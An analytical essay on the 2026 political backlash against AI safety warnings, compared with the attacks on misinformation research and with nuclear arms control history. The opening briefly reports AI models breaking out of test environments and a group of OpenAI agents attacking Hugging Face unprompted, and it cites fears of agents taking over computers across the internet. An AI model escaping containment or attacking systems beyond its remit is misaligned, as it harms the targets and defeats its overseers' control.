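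Events that summer had made such warnings easier to believe. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to.

Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents would try to do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

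Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

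*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing down. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. AI safety had rarely had such powerful support, but much of it came from people whose companies could profit from the rules that followed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and both sets of critics made use of these financial interests.

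### The left's answer

The left-wing journalist David Sirota responded on 12 September, arguing that liability laws had limited the risks of earlier technologies and could do so again, unless the companies had bought enough politicians to prevent it (Sirota 2026). He called corruption the real existential risk. The magazine *Wired* interviewed Gebru and quoted her in the headline as saying that the talk of doom was "meant to distract us".

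On 14 September The Intercept published *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), in which the columnist Natasha Lennard made the distraction claim. Whether or not the executives were sincere, she wrote, talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid harms already known. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She offered no new evidence that warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms, and earlier studies had found little sign that they do. She also suggested that the warnings might attract investment, but conceded that AI shares had fallen in the days after them.

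Three days later, Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the journalist Decca Muldowney published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), a reading list for anxious people. They blamed the alarm on "yet another 'whistleblower'" and on "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions". They quoted Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. The list included Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper and *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an article disputing that OpenAI's models had "escaped containment". The article's title raises a fair question about who was to blame, since a company is responsible for software it releases or tests carelessly. But the attack on Hugging Face was real even if a company was at fault, and blaming the company doesn't explain how to prevent a larger attack.

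Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, made the most detailed criticism of Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought Amodei's proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicted that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, the same skills as its employees and a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for a job there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

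Karpf objects to evaluation being voluntary. A law that required evaluations, paid evaluators from public funds and protected their independence would address most of that objection. Many people in AI safety would welcome such a law.

Other writers on the left did not dismiss the danger. The day after Trump called it a hoax, *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* (Walker, 2026) objected to his dismissal and to leaving companies to regulate themselves. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* left open whether AI would cause extinction and asked why private companies had the power to take such a risk. Some prominent scholars on the left would not defend AI safety against the White House, but Sanders, who had a vote in the Senate, supported the field's main warning.

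### The right's answer

Sacks, who no longer held his White House post but still advised Trump, replied to Amodei within a day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that product liability, not a government approval system, should discipline AI companies. He also said that if the companies thought they were moving too fast, they could slow down without asking for anything in return. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative website Townhall, presented this as proof that the companies did not mean what they said. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said the alarm was "becoming a panic".

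He was right that no law stops one company from slowing down. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the danger remains if they carry on. An agreement between the companies would solve this problem, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because they can be used to keep prices high and newcomers out. The companies therefore needed the government's help to slow down together.

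On 14 September, Trump wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" on Truth Social and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also said that he was a sufficient guardrail and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Lennard had accused the executives of using fear of extinction to draw attention away from data centres, while Trump treated the fear of AI and the opposition to data centres as parts of one plot. He asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). Gebru and Karpf's answer was that the executives wanted to choose the regulations.

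The Pentagon made the dispute about loyalty. One of its accounts on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House shared. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism. Scribner (2026) collected these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* and noted that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, though Amodei does not call himself an effective altruist. Gold (2026) also reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

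A 2024 survey of effective altruists, cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), found that 70% leaned left. The movement was an easy target for critics on both sides because its members were also mostly young, white and male, and could be described as an unrepresentative elite. According to Forlini, the administration attacked the movement partly because officials feared losing ground to China and worried that slower AI development would bring down a stock market that had come to depend on AI shares.

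### The same accusation and different remedies

The two sides described the companies in similar terms. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, and Gebru used the same phrase on 1 October 2026 in an interview in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were advertising faulty systems as superintelligent, and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws". Amodei had expected the accusation, and mentioned in his essay that Anthropic had faced it before because it supported regulation.

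Both sides also recommended existing law, but for different purposes. Sacks wanted courts to award damages so that Congress would not need to regulate. Karpf cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thought the agency could enforce the law far more aggressively. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supports both liability and regulation, wrote that Sacks's demand for liability was reasonable but was no argument against regulation, and that the administration had done nothing about OpenAI's security incidents. Constantin pointed out that the European Union had already chosen strict product liability, under rules due to apply from 9 December. The EU also has the AI Act, so its lawmakers evidently did not think that liability made regulation unnecessary.

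Liability alone is a weak deterrent when the possible harm is greater than a company's worth. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the danger justifies. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but only if insurers could pay, and no court can compensate anyone after an extinction. The threat of a lawsuit works much better for smaller harms, such as a faulty chatbot or a limited cyberattack.

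The law professor Zephyr Teachout made the left's case against special treatment for AI on 26 September. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she criticized AI companies for wanting their own regulator, a federal law overriding state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. On the last point she agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who had complained that AI executives wanted an antitrust exemption "as a reward" for predicting the end of the world. Hawley proposed making them liable for what their systems did.

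The table compares the positions of critics on the left with those of the two camps on the right, the investors and the populists.

| Proposal | Critics on the left | Sacks and the investors | Populists on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special regulator that approves powerful models | Teachout opposes a regulator just for AI | Against | Humans First asked for approval before release |
| An antitrust exemption so that companies can slow down together | Against | Against giving the companies anything in return | Hawley is against |
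| Stronger enforcement of liability | For | For liability, as a substitute for regulation | Hawley is for |
| A federal ban on state AI laws | Against | For | Against |

In the earlier example of the hundred votes, an existing agency survived because neither side's critics preferred the other's remedy to the status quo. The investors would not want Khan's aggressive enforcement, and Teachout would not want an industry free of state laws, so by that test neither remedy could win a majority that combined left and right.

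But in September the supporters of AI safety were asking for something new, which reverses the effect. Suppose the hundred members vote on a proposal for an AI regulator. The 40 on the right oppose it as a burden, the 35 on the left as a gift to the companies, and only the 25 in the centre support it. It fails by 75 to 25, even though the left and right disagree about everything else. Opposed critics can block a new institution without agreeing on an alternative, as long as both sides prefer the status quo.

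The real groups are less united. If 10 members of the right followed Humans First instead of Sacks, the proposal would need only 16 of the 35 on the left to pass by 51 to 49. The dispute within the left therefore matters a lot for AI safety. An antitrust exemption is less likely to pass because Hawley and Teachout both oppose it. An agreement to slow down would be hard to reach without that exemption.

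### Who spread the attacks online

Tyler Johnston, who campaigns for AI safety, tried to find out how much of the right's reaction came from the industry. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on the website Model Republic, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR and arguing that liability law could replace regulation. He then counted how many times a day the accounts used each line.

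All nine had circulated for some time, and each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or advocacy groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Others belonged to commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few to people on the left who regard fears about AI as hype. Johnston concluded that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the campaign.

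The timing is weak evidence of coordination. A series of posts with 173 million views would set off a burst of criticism even if the critics had never spoken to each other, and Amodei's praise of METR gave them all a reason to discuss it. The choice of accounts is a bigger problem. Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the criticism, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with a financial interest. A better study would take a random sample of posts from both sides of the AI risk debate and have people classify them without seeing who wrote them, before anyone checked for ties to the industry. Evidence of shared instructions or payments would be stronger still.

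The analysis shows that some of the loudest people complaining about a funded campaign had funding and political connections of their own. Johnston admits that many well-funded groups also promote concern about AI risk and writes that the accusation fits both sides, but neither side's funding settles whether AI is dangerous.

### Support across the parties

Politicians from both parties had already worked together against the AI industry in 2025, when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1. The moratorium had come close to passing, according to Transformer. Its supporters had put a ten-year version into Trump's main budget bill so quietly that Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill in the House without knowing it was there. Seventeen Republican governors then objected. Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee,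 but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others protested to her office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates the agreement, because senators voted after it was clear the moratorium would fail. Many of the moratorium's opponents also cared mainly about children's safety or states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

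By autumn 2026 the concern was broader. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of adults, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. People may say AI is developing too fast because of electricity bills or lost jobs, so the second poll measures more than support for AI safety.

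These polls give no sign that Trump's attacks quickly turned Republicans against caution. Forlini observes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the attacks began, but Coxon's posts and the executives' warnings began at the same time, and either could explain the growth. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI's prominence in voters' minds rose more in one week than in the previous year. Some people Forlini describes feared that attacks on effective altruism would destroy the emerging agreement between the parties. That could still happen, since voters often take months to learn their party's position.

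### From the accord to December

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling himself the Hoax Buster, Trump signed voluntary safety standards at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other executives. He spent part of the ceremony praising the industry and its lead, according to the transcript Goodman published. The agreement set up no system of approvals, which gave the right what Sacks had asked for, but it offered little to critics on the left who objected to self-regulation.

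Trump announced an AI task force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters reported, he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any "robust" form of regulation, according to Bloomberg.

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Duran called the result a "crushing blow" to Silicon Valley's dreams of dominance. The industry had treated the elections as important. Transformer reported that technology companies and investors had pledged $200 million in August 2025 to new political groups that would oppose politicians sceptical of AI. But voters were also considering a war with Iran and the cost of living, and a national result cannot show how many were thinking about AI. Those who voted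 against the industry did not necessarily support AI safety either, because a voter who opposes a local data centre may agree with Lennard that talk of extinction is a distraction.

Outside evaluation continued despite the attacks on it. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the access Amodei had promised. The company can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. This answers some of Karpf's doubts about the evaluators' independence, but the arrangement is still voluntary. On 3 December, less than three months after Sacks compared outside evaluators to censors, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

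The criticism may have helped to keep these measures voluntary, since some of the critics were advising the president or working for him. But Trump had opposed regulation of AI long before September, and the companies had their own reasons to prefer promises to laws. Any effect of the left's criticism on the accord is even harder to find. Critics on the left wanted enforcement by public agencies, and they would have had to persuade an administration that was calling the danger a hoax.

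## Misinformation research, 2020 to 2026

Critics on the right who call AI safety censorship often compare it to misinformation research, which they had opposed for years before they turned to AI. Scholars and journalists, some of them on the left, had also criticised misinformation research a few years before it lost one of its best-known American centres in 2024 and many of its federal grants in 2025. These losses may therefore help show whether criticism from a field's own side helps its opponents.

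### Tickets and task forces

Misinformation researchers study how false claims spread, who believes them and what might correct them. Many reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods spread on purpose. The subject grew quickly after 2016, when many journalists blamed false stories shared on Facebook for Trump's election. Between 2015 and 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which finances much of American science, awarded 419 grants that mentioned either word, up from 50 in the previous decade, according to Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*. Some of that growth may be because the words became fashionable. The work ranged from psychology to computer security. Lisa Fazio of Vanderbilt University, for example, studied how repeating a lie makes people more likely to believe it.

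The political fight was mainly about a few projects that reported posts to social media companies. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, both founded in 2019, joined two other groups in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. Stanford also belonged to the Virality Project, which dealt with claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

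The projects recorded suspicious posts as "tickets" in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. One ticket concerned a tweet from 4 November 2020 about postal ballots in Georgia. According to the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group*, the ticket went to Twitter, Facebook, TikTok and, apparently, a task force at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Twitter later removed the tweet.

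Tickets like this are the critics' best evidence because they put researchers, officials and companies in the same conversation about what people were saying. They do not show that Twitter acted because of them, or that CISA asked it to. Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri* says that the university's projects never censored speech, called for censorship or took down posts. That is true in the sense that only a company can delete posts from its own site, but a company may find a report harder to ignore if it knows that a government agency has also seen it.

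### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023 and set up a Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government under Jim Jordan, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee. The committee wrote to researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington, Clemson University and the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute. Dissatisfied with Stanford's answer, it issued a subpoena on 12 April that gave the Observatory 16 days to hand over its documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation*. The subpoena covered all communications with any company about "the accuracy or truth of content". The Observatory studies rumours, so this was a large part of its work. In June the committee threatened legal action.

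The subcommittee published its conclusions that November in a report, accusing "pseudo-experts and bureaucrats" in the title of working together to censor Americans. Its final report, released in December 2024, was 17,019 pages long, according to Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024), but it also covered the subcommittee's other investigations.

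Conservative groups also sued. America First Legal brought a case against the Observatory's founding director Alex Stamos, Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, and others. By June 2024 the Observatory faced two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries. Michigan Public (2024) reported that researchers at Stanford, Washington and other institutions had faced online harassment and that legal fees had reached millions of dollars.

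That month Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the centre was winding down. Stamos had left his position the previous November. Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research director, Renée DiResta, and some of the remaining staff, from a team of eight, had been told to look for other jobs. Stanford disputed that the centre was closing. The Election Integrity Partnership had already announced that it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) recounts that Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" He contin­ued to demand the Observatory's documents.

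### What the Supreme Court decided

On 26 June 2024, twelve days after Jordan's post, the Supreme Court ruled in Murthy v. Missouri, the best-known of the lawsuits. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had accused federal officials of pressing companies to suppress posts about the pandemic and the 2020 election. They wanted a court order to stop officials from doing so in future.

The Court threw the case out by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused, or is likely to cause, and that a court can remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that there was no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions the plaintiffs complained of (Howe, *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*). Companies had their own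 policies on false claims and could have applied them without prompting.

The Court did not decide whether officials had broken the law, so its ruling neither confirmed nor refuted the censorship charge. Calvert (2024), in *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri*, stresses that the Court never reached the question of coercion. The three dissenters thought the plaintiffs had standing and described a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by senior officials. The ruling also left open whether researchers had done anything wrong, because the defendants were officials and agencies.

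The case ended in March 2026, when the states settled with a federal government that now agreed with them. Under a consent decree, a court-enforceable agreement, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them suppress lawful posts. The agencies may still give companies information and publicly call a post wrong. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* calls the ban permanent, but Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the two states.

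The decree states that speech does not lose its constitutional protection because officials, journalists or academics call it misinformation, which few scholars would dispute. It does not restrict researchers. In May 2026 the Justice Department settled a similar case, Berenson v. Biden. Neither case required a court to test the new administration's account of what the previous one had done.

### The grants

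On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order against federal censorship. On 18 April 2025 the NSF announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used against Americans' free speech "in a manner that advances a preferred narrative". It began cancelling grants the same day.

The NSF did not publish a full list of the projects whose grants it cancelled, so estimates vary. The figures below come from Eos, Indicator, Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) and Myers's *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (2025).

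| What the figure covers | Grants | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, all subjects, according to the Department of Government Efficiency | 402 | $233 million |
| First wave, all subjects, according to Nextgov/FCW | over 400 | about $328 million |
| All NSF cancellations by mid-May 2025 | more than 1,400 | more than $1 billion |
| Misinformation grants possibly affected by the first wave | 136 | $93.9 million |
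| Misinformation grants confirmed cancelled in the first wave | at least 25 | $24.5 million |

Researchers had already spent most of the $24.5 million, leaving about $7.5 million for the NSF to take back. Indicator heard back from only about a fifth of the researchers it contacted, so it multiplied the $7.5 million by four or five and estimated a total loss of roughly $30 million. This assumes that researchers who did not reply lost their grants as often as those who did. People who had just lost a grant had more reason to reply, so the true figure may be lower, although fear of retaliation could have kept some of them from replying.

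Many of the cancellations made little sense as a defence of free speech. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the University of Colorado, lost a grant for work on getting around censorship in China. He suspected that officials had seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it. Another cancelled project mentioned misinformation in its summary but was producing teaching material about AI. None of the summaries the *New York Times* reviewed contained a call for censorship. The cuts also affected at least one of the misinformation scholars X quotes on its page about Community Notes, a system for adding context to posts. Indicator calls the system notionally "pro-speech".

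The National Institutes of Health also cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including some on how false claims undermine cancer treatment. The Pentagon cut its Minerva programme for social science, which had paid for a study of Russian propaganda before the invasion of Ukraine. The FBI closed its unit on foreign influence operations.

*New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross 2026) reports that cancellations of science grants became rare after a further round at two health agencies in early 2026, but that the number of new grants had fallen very low. In May Ross detected the NSF's first outright cancellation since 2025. The government also put pressure on the field through immigration policy. In 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners who had worked on misinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation. According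 to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, the policy also exposed researchers already in the country to detention and deportation, and some cut back their work or stopped speaking in public.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and Protect Democracy challenged the policy in court in March 2026. A federal judge suspended it on 14 July, finding that it had probably singled people out for views the First Amendment protects, as Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports. In November the court sided with the researchers again in a dispute over how much of the policy the suspension covered. The suspension is temporary, and the case continues.

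### Critics who wanted better research

The best-known criticism from outside the right came from Joseph Bernstein, a BuzzFeed News reporter, in *Harper's* magazine in September 2021. He described a new field, which he called "Big Disinfo", that had grown up between universities, the press and policy institutes. In a passage that beSpacific reproduced, he called the field "a kind of EPA for content", after the US Environmental Protection Agency, because it treated bad information as pollution and assumed that exposure to it harmed people.

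Bernstein thought the evidence for that harm was weak. Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation*, which praised the essay, quotes his main examples. Researchers at Stanford and New York University had calculated in 2017 that the false stories they had collected would have changed vote shares in 2016 by hundredths of a percentage point if one false article were as persuasive as one televised campaign advertisement. In another study, more than 90% of the Facebook users examined had never shared an article from a fake news site. According to a 2018 review of the field, researchers had not agreed on what "disinformation" meant.

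These findings count against the idea that fake news decided the 2016 election, but they do not show that misinformation is harmless. People can read a false story without sharing it, and the effect could be large for the few who see such stories every day even if the average effect is small. A false claim about a vaccine may do more harm than one about a candidate, because a reader who believes it may refuse the vaccine.

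Bernstein also asked who benefited from the alarm. Facebook sells advertising by promising that it can influence people, so it could hardly argue that nothing on its site persuaded anyone. Critics who described its power to manipulate reinforced that promise. Established newspapers and universities had lost authority and hoped to regain it as judges of what was true. Some critics of AI safety similarly argue that warnings about superintelligence advertise AI companies' products.

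Rachel Kuo and Alice Marwick made a different criticism from inside the field. In *Critical disinformation studies* (Kuo and Marwick, 2021), they also rejected the comparison with pollution, because it implies that Americans once shared a healthy supply of facts. They pointed out that newspapers long portrayed Black people as dangerous criminals, and that officials and the press spread the false claim that Japanese Americans were a security threat during the Second World War. On this view, disinformation research has to explain whose power a falsehood serves, and studying only Facebook and Twitter will miss most of the answer. They wanted the field to study history, race and institutions, and to make "explicit commitments to justice and equality".

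In *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi argued that alarm about misinformation went beyond the evidence. They called for better measurement and warned against treating clicks and shares as proof that people believe what they see, or assuming that false stories change behaviour when their readers often agreed with them already.

None of these critics wanted the field closed. In an interview described by the podcast SH!TPOST, Bernstein said he hoped correcting its flaws would lead to better work. He wanted researchers to claim less, while Kuo and Marwick wanted them to study more and take a moral position. Following Kuo and Marwick's advice would not have satisfied the right, which already accused researchers of partisanship, and would have given Jordan more to quote as evidence. In terms of the earlier hundred-vote example, all these critics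 preferred the status quo to abolition, so they could not have formed a majority with House Republicans.

### Did the criticism help the attackers?

Critics can help an attack without wanting it to succeed, for instance by giving the attackers arguments to borrow. A reader commenting on Techdirt's article quickly turned Bernstein's doubts about definitions into the censorship charge, writing that disinformation was any political opinion "you would prefer to censor rather than explain". The language of the two campaigns also overlapped, though neither side need have copied the other. Lawfare's *The Disinformation Industrial Complex* was a 2021 podcast about Bernstein's essay, and Republicans later attacked a "censorship industrial complex". Both phrases adapt President Eisenhower's often-imitated "military-industrial complex".

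The official documents show little sign of borrowing from the scholars' complaints. The House committee relied on the tickets and the Stanford projects' own published reports to press its subpoena. The NSF justified its cuts entirely on free speech grounds and did not mention weak evidence or poor definitions. The term "pseudo-experts" comes closest to the scholars' complaints, but politicians could have used it without having read them. Searching the subcommittee's final report for the names of Bernstein and the others would be a better test.

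The timing also counts against the idea that scholars started the campaign. Social media companies suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, and the suspensions became one of the campaign's main grievances. The essays by Bernstein and by Kuo and Marwick came out later that year.

Criticism did not leave the field without defenders, unlike in the case of the missing defender described earlier. Several free-speech organisations defended it, though they had their own reasons to distrust official action against misinformation. FIRE's *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* called government labelling of misinformation a "free-speech nightmare" but also urged the committee to withdraw its subpoena to Stanford. Alex Abdo of the Knight Institute argued that researchers have a right to study what they like and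 to urge companies to remove posts, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack*. Techdirt, which had called Bernstein's essay "fantastic" and agreed that the field exaggerated, still took the researchers' side against the government over visas in Masnick (2026), *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*.

In May 2025 a dozen House Democrats also objected, in a letter to the NSF's acting director that accused the administration of unparalleled hostility to American science. They were in the minority and could not make the agency restore any grants.

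The research did lose the companies as defenders. Facebook and Twitter had once supported it, but Myers notes that both retreated from moderating content, Twitter after Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X. The projects at the centre of the dispute depended on the companies, since reporting a false post achieves little if nobody at the company acts on the report. Musk's politics and the risk of offending Republicans explain this retreat better than an essay in *Harper's* does.

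The universities had more freedom to choose. Stanford defended its researchers in public and filed a brief in the Supreme Court, but it let the Observatory shrink. The University of Washington faced lawsuits and Republican attacks over the same partnership, but in 2024 its centre still had about 20 researchers working on misinformation, according to GeekWire. Scholarly criticism cannot explain the difference, because it applied equally to both. Two centres are too few to establish the cause, but they suggest that a university can sustain such a group under this kind of attack if it is willing to accept the consequences.

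### Control of subpoenas and grants

A simpler explanation for most of the losses is that one party had the power to cause them. A House majority can issue subpoenas without minority votes, and a president's appointees can cancel grants without asking Congress. Even if every scholar on the left had praised misinformation research, Jordan could have sent the same letters and the NSF could have made the same cuts.

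The pattern of the cuts fits this explanation. The NSF cancelled projects that had little in common except certain words, along with hundreds of grants on diversity, equity and inclusion, a subject Bernstein's argument did not cover. If officials had been acting on the scholars' criticisms, they would have cancelled studies with vague definitions or exaggerated claims and spared the careful ones. One cancelled project was about false health information that "disproportionately hurts minority groups". Kuo and Marwick might have approved of that emphasis, but projects without it lost their funding too.

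But control of the government was not enough by itself. The NSF awarded 174 grants mentioning misinformation or disinformation during Trump's first term, not far below the 207 under Biden. Between Trump's two terms, Republicans came to believe that researchers had helped to silence them. The tickets, the pandemic and the suspension of Trump's accounts all contributed to that belief, and none depended on the field's scholarly critics.

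Researchers did better where a decision required someone outside the party to agree. The plaintiffs in Murthy lost before a Supreme Court with a conservative majority, and the State Department had to suspend its visa policy because one judge found it probably unlawful. But these rulings did not reimburse Stanford for its legal bills or restore any grants.

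## Nuclear arms control between hawks and disarmers

American specialists in nuclear arms control also lost jobs and money in 1973, when President Nixon purged the small agency where many of them worked. He could do this without winning a vote first. Among the specialists' critics, hawks thought arms control weakened the United States, while disarmers thought it helped both superpowers go on building weapons. Yet arms control outlived the purge, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles.

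### How arms control differed from disarmament

By about 1960 Washington and Moscow had both offered plans for general and complete disarmament. Each government arranged the steps so that the other would object, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a website on nuclear policy. A group of American academics began looking for something both governments could accept. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated deterrence, the threat of retaliation, as the basis of security and asked how to make it more reliable, which sometimes meant improving a country's ability to retaliate. Schelling complained that officials still talked as though disarmament could only save money.

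A year later Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote the definition of arms control that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls the most widely used. They started from the idea that enemies share some interests: avoiding a war that neither intends, reducing the costs and risks of competing in arms, and limiting the violence of any war that breaks out.

These aims can lead to advice that differs from a disarmer's. Suppose two countries each keep 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos and faces retaliation from the other 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles can destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80 left. In a crisis, each government would then be tempted to fire first for fear of losing its missiles.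 A disarmer would want fewer missiles, while an arms control specialist would first want missiles that could survive an attack, for example on submarines. The specialist might also distrust very deep cuts, because a few hidden missiles matter more when the other side has only ten.

The two schools were still close enough in 1960 to publish together. The contents page of the journal *Daedalus*' issue *Arms Control* (1960) lists both Schelling's essay and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament.

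Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and its officials spent years trying to distance themselves from the word "disarmament". In *The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency: Effective?*, Clarke (1975) recounts that when one official briefed a senator on the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, the senator replied that the official was too junior to realise that this was treason. A deputy director told Clarke that he would not call himself an arms controller either.

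### Two complaints about the same agreement

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year agreement on long-range missiles. The agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missiles than the United States, which had more warheads.

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, was liberal on domestic questions and a hawk on defence. According to an interview in WGBH's *Senator Jackson's Understanding of the SALT I Treaty*, he did not mind parity but wanted to stop the momentum of the Soviet build-up, which Nixon's officials wrongly claimed the agreement had done. The Committee on the Present Danger, formed in 1976, grew out of similar doubts about the talks, according to the Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992*. It warned that Soviet superiority could leave Americans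 to choose between war and giving in to pressure. Hawks also feared that agreements made Americans complacent. The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986) reports that Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency under Ronald Reagan, said SALT II had led the United States to slacken its defence effort.

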